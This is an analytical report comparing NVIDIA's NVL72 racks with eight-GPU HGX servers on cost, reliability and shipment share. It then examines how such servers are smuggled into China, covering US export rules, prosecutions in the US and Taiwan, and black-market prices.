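NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one NVLink domain inside a liquid-cooled rack. NVIDIA's design for clusters of these racks repeats a unit of 18 trays with 72 GPUs, according to *NVIDIA NVL72 AI Factory* (2026). Each GPU in an HGX B200 has the same NVLink speed but can reach only seven others over NVLink.

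Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from a larger domain. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text for one user if communication were the only limit. At each layer, a GPU must send each of 32 tokens to nine experts and receive the results, which takes about 121 microseconds over a 400 Gb/s network link. Doubling that to allow for two alternating batches and multiplying by 61 layers gives 14.76 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second. With NVL72's 900 GB/s in each direction, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

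That eighteenfold gap is just the ratio of the two connection speeds, and Zhao and colleagues call the higher figure purely theoretical. The calculation also assumes one expert per GPU, but DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer and the rack has 72 GPUs, so each GPU would have to hold several. The GPUs would also spend time on calculations that the estimate leaves out. The larger domain does have an advantage, but the figure of 1,200 tokens per second does not predict what a customer would get.

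HGX servers suit buyers who want Intel or AMD processors, because the GB200 NVL72 uses NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPU. They also allow much smaller purchases. A B200 server costs several hundred thousand dollars, while Patel and Nishball put a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.1 million.

The price per GPU may not differ much between an HGX B200 server and a GB200 NVL72, however. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 on its own and about $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU for a GB200 NVL72. If an HGX B200 server cost 38% more than its GPUs alone, as the DGX H100 did in 2023, it would cost $41,000 to $55,000 per GPU.

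Another argument for HGX is that if a server fails, its owner can take eight GPUs out of service for repair and leave the rest of the rack running. In an NVL72, a copper backplane connects all 72 GPUs. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the backplane was still not very reliable, even after lengthy testing, and that the tools for finding faults were poor. Meta had already found NVLink faults hard to trace in eight-GPU servers, because a failed connection often made a program stall without a clear error message.

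### The August 2025 comparison and what changed afterwards

Patel and Nishball compared the costs for a very large cloud company:

| | H100 server | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 72 |
| Price of server or rack | $190,000 | $3.1 million |
| Total with network, storage and other items | $250,000 | $3.9 million |
| Total per GPU | about $31,000 | about $54,000 |
| Power per GPU | 700 W | 1,200 W |

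After adding running costs, they estimated that each GPU in an NVL72 cost 1.6 times as much to own as an H100, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. They wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 NVL72, and that the most advanced models were still trained on H100s, H200s and Google's own chips.

Software can make about as much difference. In the GPT-3 test, better software alone made H100s 57% faster between January and December 2024. The mid-2025 comparison was therefore between a mature system and a newer one that Patel and Nishball expected to improve a lot by the end of the year. The comparison also combined two changes, a newer GPU and a larger NVLink domain. To isolate the benefit of the rack, a buyer would need to compare it with an HGX B200 server.

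The biggest buyers adopted the racks without waiting for that comparison. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra AI Servers to Lead the AI Infrastructure Race*, reported that the largest cloud companies were aggressively adopting GB200 systems, and linked the racks to advanced models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This is weak evidence about training, since companies also use them to run finished models.

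In *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026), the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce expects racks with the newer GB300 to contribute most to NVIDIA's shipments in 2026, followed in 2027 by racks with Rubin GPUs. It also expects the five largest North American cloud companies' share of rack purchases to fall from about 70% in 2025 to 60% in 2026, as others buy more. It names xAI, which built Colossus from HGX servers, among the growing rack customers.

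NVIDIA announced details of its next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe it in *Vera Rubin* as the second generation of the same rack design, with compute trays that have no internal cables. The cable-free trays could make assembly and repair easier, but they do not show whether the backplane has become more reliable.

NVIDIA is also continuing the eight-GPU line. Suppliers cited in DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA藍圖曝AI轉向整機櫃 Rubin Ultra、Groq 3 LPX-Next 2H27接棒* (September 2026) expected both Rubin NVL8 and the 72-GPU racks to enter volume production in the second half of 2026. By November, Vera Rubin faced supply constraints, according to *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026).

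### How many GPUs still go into HGX servers?

There appears to be no reliable public figure for HGX's share of shipments in 2025 or 2026. NVIDIA divides its data center revenue into computing and networking and, according to Epoch AI, does not consistently report sales by chip, let alone by server type. Epoch AI concludes that most B200s are sold in GB200 systems and calls NVL72 the "overwhelmingly popular" form for Blackwell GPUs, but gives no percentage.

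Analysts' forecasts do not show HGX's share of shipments. TrendForce (2026) estimated in April that Blackwell would make up more than 70% of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments in 2026, Rubin 22% and the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, 7%. However, it counts the GB300, used in the racks, together with the B300, used in HGX servers. The Hopper figure cannot be used as HGX's share either, because it leaves out every HGX B200 and B300.

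TrendForce's *2026 Global Data Center Trends* expects NVIDIA to aim its racks at the major cloud companies in 2026, and HGX and the modular MGX server designs at "edge AI" customers, who usually run AI at smaller sites close to their users. That seems too narrow for HGX, since NVIDIA's own design for it goes up to 1,024 GPUs and covers training. But the general direction matches TrendForce's *NVIDIA FY1Q27 AI Server Outlook*, which describes NVIDIA as prioritizing racks to increase their share.

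HGX therefore probably accounts for well under half of Blackwell GPUs. Any more precise figure would need a stated unit, such as GPUs or systems, because one NVL72 rack contains as many GPUs as nine HGX servers.

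## Why are eight-GPU servers smuggled into China, and how much is known about it?

The United States requires a licence to export NVIDIA's most powerful AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. In 2026, prosecutors in the US and Taiwan brought several cases over complete servers, the largest involving at least $510 million of equipment. By December, dealers in China were asking about $3 million for an eight-GPU B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the US. The number of servers that reach China is much less certain.

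Few reports on smuggling mention HGX. A B300 server from Supermicro is almost certainly an HGX machine, but it is harder to tell whether a server is HGX when the source does not name the GPU, as in the largest American case.

### What needs a licence

NVIDIA (2023) told investors in an October filing that a new US rule covered chips including the A100, the H100, and the A800 and H800, which it had made for China. The rule also covered any system containing one of these chips, and NVIDIA gave DGX and HGX as examples. A smuggler therefore gains no legal advantage by shipping a finished server instead of loose GPUs.

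A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery abroad, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, restates in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to supply a company whose parent is Chinese, wherever the company is. The bureau dates this requirement to November 2023.

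In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. Exporters must show that US customers will not have to wait longer, and a US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of those to US customers. The change applies only to exports from the US, so a dealer in Malaysia who wants to send H200s on to China still faces a presumption of denial.

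Blackwell GPUs are too powerful to qualify. The limit is a "total processing performance" score of 21,000, and a B200 scores about 36,000. The score is a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

On November 16, 2026, the bureau announced two further restrictions, which took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains both:

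- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US.
- They also need one if they know that a data center anywhere will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a score of 12 million. An HGX B200 server scores 288,000, so 42 of them would exceed the limit. Linked data centers count together.

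### Why smugglers want the whole server

An eight-GPU server comes assembled and tested, so it works soon after delivery. A buyer of loose SXM modules would also need a baseboard, a host and someone able to put them together. Testing matters more than usual here because NVIDIA refuses to service or support diverted B300 systems, according to *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a report on the trade by the Chinese technology site 快科技.

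An eight-GPU server is also easy to move and resell. An air-cooled one can be shipped in a crate as ordinary freight, and the buyer does not need a data center with liquid cooling. Many companies make these servers, and dealers can sell them one at a time. Each sale puts another company between NVIDIA and the final user.

Delays at data centers also help smugglers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). So a warehouse full of unopened boxes is not suspicious in itself, and an inspector may have to open them to learn anything.

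### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

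The $2.5 billion is the total the company bought, not the amount that reached China. Prosecutors put a value on the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. At 2026 US prices for H200 and B200 servers, that would be roughly 1,000 to 1,600 machines. An FBI official quoted in the prosecutors' announcement says "hundreds of servers", which would be consistent with that value only if the average price was more than $510,000.

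Before Supermicro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's stock in August 2025, the defendants allegedly prepared thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the staff counted 2,107 servers. Some of the dummies allegedly reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say a camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

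Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on November 12, 2026, and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Sun's plea makes the account more credible, but no jury has yet heard the evidence against Liaw. Neither Supermicro nor NVIDIA is a defendant.

### Taiwan's case and the order that failed

On August 24, 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager and two Supermicro employees. They allege that the group obtained 130 B300 servers and got 74 of them to China. According to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 did not leave Taiwan.

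Prosecutors say some defendants used fake websites and false information to get around the controls. According to their document, company staff must visit the customer when an order is for more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese route carried exactly eight, possibly to avoid such a visit.

In the third case, the sellers' checks worked. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers for China in the name of companies in Thailand. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a restricted chip, for about $170 million. He later paid more than $20 million towards them. The server maker became suspicious when English asked it to copy Zheng, whose company was based in China, on their emails. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai buyer.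 That sale fell through, as did a later attempt to buy 500 more servers.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* also reports a December 2023 purchase order for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. That is close to the $270,000 estimated for a DGX H100 that year. The order is for Supermicro's SYS-821GE-TNHR model, and CRN writes that English later asked for H100s, so these were probably HGX H100 servers. The similar price does not show that they were equivalent to a DGX H100, because their GPU, memory and storage configuration is unknown.

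NVIDIA told CRN that the failed orders proved its checks work well. The checks did work against outsiders in this case, but in the other two cases prosecutors accuse people inside the companies that were supposed to do the checking.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (US) | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
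| Nine defendants (Taiwan) | 74 of 130 B300 servers reached China | Charged in August |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (US) | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, neither completed | Charged in March |

Other American cases involve GPUs rather than complete servers, or equipment that reports do not describe precisely. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that NVIDIA's markings were removed at a warehouse and the goods relabelled "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, and reports some guilty pleas and judgments and one decision that excluded key evidence.

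### What a B300 server costs in China

The most detailed account of the market is *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an October report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. It gives a US factory price of about $550,000 and asking prices in Shenzhen for April, September and October. In November, Downing (2026) reported a price of $2.8 million in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The headline uses the word "rack", but the price fits a single server. The December figure comes from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

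| Date in 2026 | Asking price | Multiple of $550,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | 1.5–1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| June | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 | 快科技 |
| September | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| November 9 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| November 26 | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Ferreira |
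| December 3 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

The dollar figures for Caijing's prices use the magazine's own exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan.

Much of the disagreement about the premium arises because reports use prices from different dates. The choice of US price also matters. 快科技 compared a Chinese price of $1.1 million with a US price of $400,000, a ratio of 2.75, but a US price of $550,000 would give a ratio of 2. Chinese reports sometimes give the markup instead of the ratio, so a "premium of nearly two times" can mean that a server sells for almost three times the US price.

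These are also asking prices, and it is hard to tell how many buyers pay them. Caijing followed a middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing a rumour of 1,000 B300s in stock. At a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen. One seller would sell him a single server only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. The middleman hoped for a commission of about $5,000 per server, but after two months he had not completed a sale. Several dealers may be quoting prices for the same server, or for one that does not exist. The Washington Post could not authenticate the servers it was offered.

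The price rise still looks real, since several reports show it over eight months, but it doesn't show whether smuggling is getting harder. Stricter enforcement would reduce supply and raise the price, but stronger demand from Chinese AI companies would also raise it and could draw in more smuggled servers. 快科技 attributed the rise up to June to a crackdown on transit routes. Testing that explanation would require knowing how many servers dealers sold, which should have fallen if supply was the cause and risen if demand was. Those sales figures don't seem to be public.

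The November rules cannot explain most of the increase, because the price had already reached $2.8 million a week before the bureau announced them.

### A drop in the bucket?

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s on the network of the state-owned China Telecom. NVIDIA responded that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Thirty-two GPUs would fill four servers, and Lava could not tell where they physically were. This is one firm's finding on one network, so it gives only a minimum for the total.

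The best-known outside estimate, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is much larger. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000, enough to fill 17,500 eight-GPU servers. The range is wide because CNAS had to infer the size of a hidden trade from incomplete evidence, so the median is only a rough estimate.

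Two later figures allow a rough check of CNAS's range. Tom's Hardware also mentions a 2025 report that Chinese companies had smuggled in $1 billion of NVIDIA chips in three months. That would buy at most about 2,500 B200 servers, or 20,000 GPUs, at US prices, and fewer at Chinese prices. If prosecutors are right, the $510 million in the Supermicro case would amount to about 8,000 to 13,000 GPUs in a few weeks. The two figures may overlap, and neither covers 2024. They make the bottom of CNAS's range look low for 2025, but they are not enough to confirm the median. No comparable estimate for 2026 appears to be public.

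NVIDIA and its critics may also be judging the scale of smuggling by different measures. Even 140,000 GPUs could be a small part of NVIDIA's worldwide sales, but that is many times the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

Huang changed NVIDIA's position somewhat on December 3, 2026, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. In the reported testimony, he did not estimate how much was smuggled, and he maintained that NVIDIA had obeyed the export rules.

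He blamed the supply chain, saying the smuggled computers came "from our customers' customers' customer". That fits the way HGX servers reach the market, but it fits the Taiwanese indictment less well, because prosecutors call an NVIDIA manager the key figure in authorizing the release of the B300s.

### Megaspeed and the rack in Shanghai

An NVL72 rack, with its 72 GPUs and liquid cooling, seems much harder to smuggle than an eight-GPU server. If size alone prevented smuggling, smuggling would decline as NVIDIA's customers moved to racks.

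At least one rack appears to have reached China anyway. In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan documents filed by a company called Shanghai Shuoyao, which had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as security for 96 million yuan ($14 million). Bloomberg used a serial number in the documents and a public warranty database to identify the rack's manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Gigabyte later traced the rack to a customer in Malaysia, according to *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (Radar Digital, 2026).

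There is good evidence for one rack, though a loan filing does not prove that the rack works. The loan is also surprisingly large, since a big cloud company paid about $3.1 million for a GB200 rack in 2025. The lender may have taken other security as well, or valued the rack at Chinese prices. At $3 million for eight GPUs, the rack's 72 would be worth $27 million.

How the rack was transported is not public. Smugglers could have taken it apart, because its GPUs sit in 18 separate trays, but they would then have needed someone able to reassemble and cool it. A rack's size probably makes it harder to smuggle and limits the number of possible buyers. Servers still seem to be the more common choice, based on the same set of filings, in which another company at the Shanghai site listed 32 servers with H200s and one GB200 server.

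The site has links to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. Jensen Huang told senators that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Malaysian trade records obtained by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, enough for about 244 rack systems. Importing them into Malaysia was not smuggling, and the records do not show that any went on to China. The imports do raise doubts about NVIDIA's control over its sales, because the company says it had banned shipments to Megaspeed five months earlier. Bloomberg also found that NVIDIA's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware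 partners was 50,000 too low.

NVIDIA has given different reasons for the ban. Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections: "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." But a person familiar with an earlier call told Bloomberg that NVIDIA's general counsel had blamed bad publicity about Alice Huang. In mid-November 2025, NVIDIA had said its checks found everything where it should be.

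### The first weeks of the November rules

The new rules quickly affected the legal market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers began offering thousands of B300s originally intended for data centers serving Chinese customers. Data centers in Asia tried to rent their spare capacity to Americans instead, and NVIDIA reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

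方 reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while the US price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. One would expect this if Chinese companies lost access to GPUs abroad and had to compete for those at home. But ample supply in the US may explain some of the difference, and rents there were already falling.

The rules could either reduce smuggling or increase it. Licence requirements for Malaysia and Indonesia make it harder to buy a server legally and redirect it later. But the rules leave Asian owners with B300s they cannot use as planned, while dealers in China are offering several times the US price. In early December, resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers were out of stock and that buyers who wanted a machine immediately had to settle for an H200, H100 or A100.
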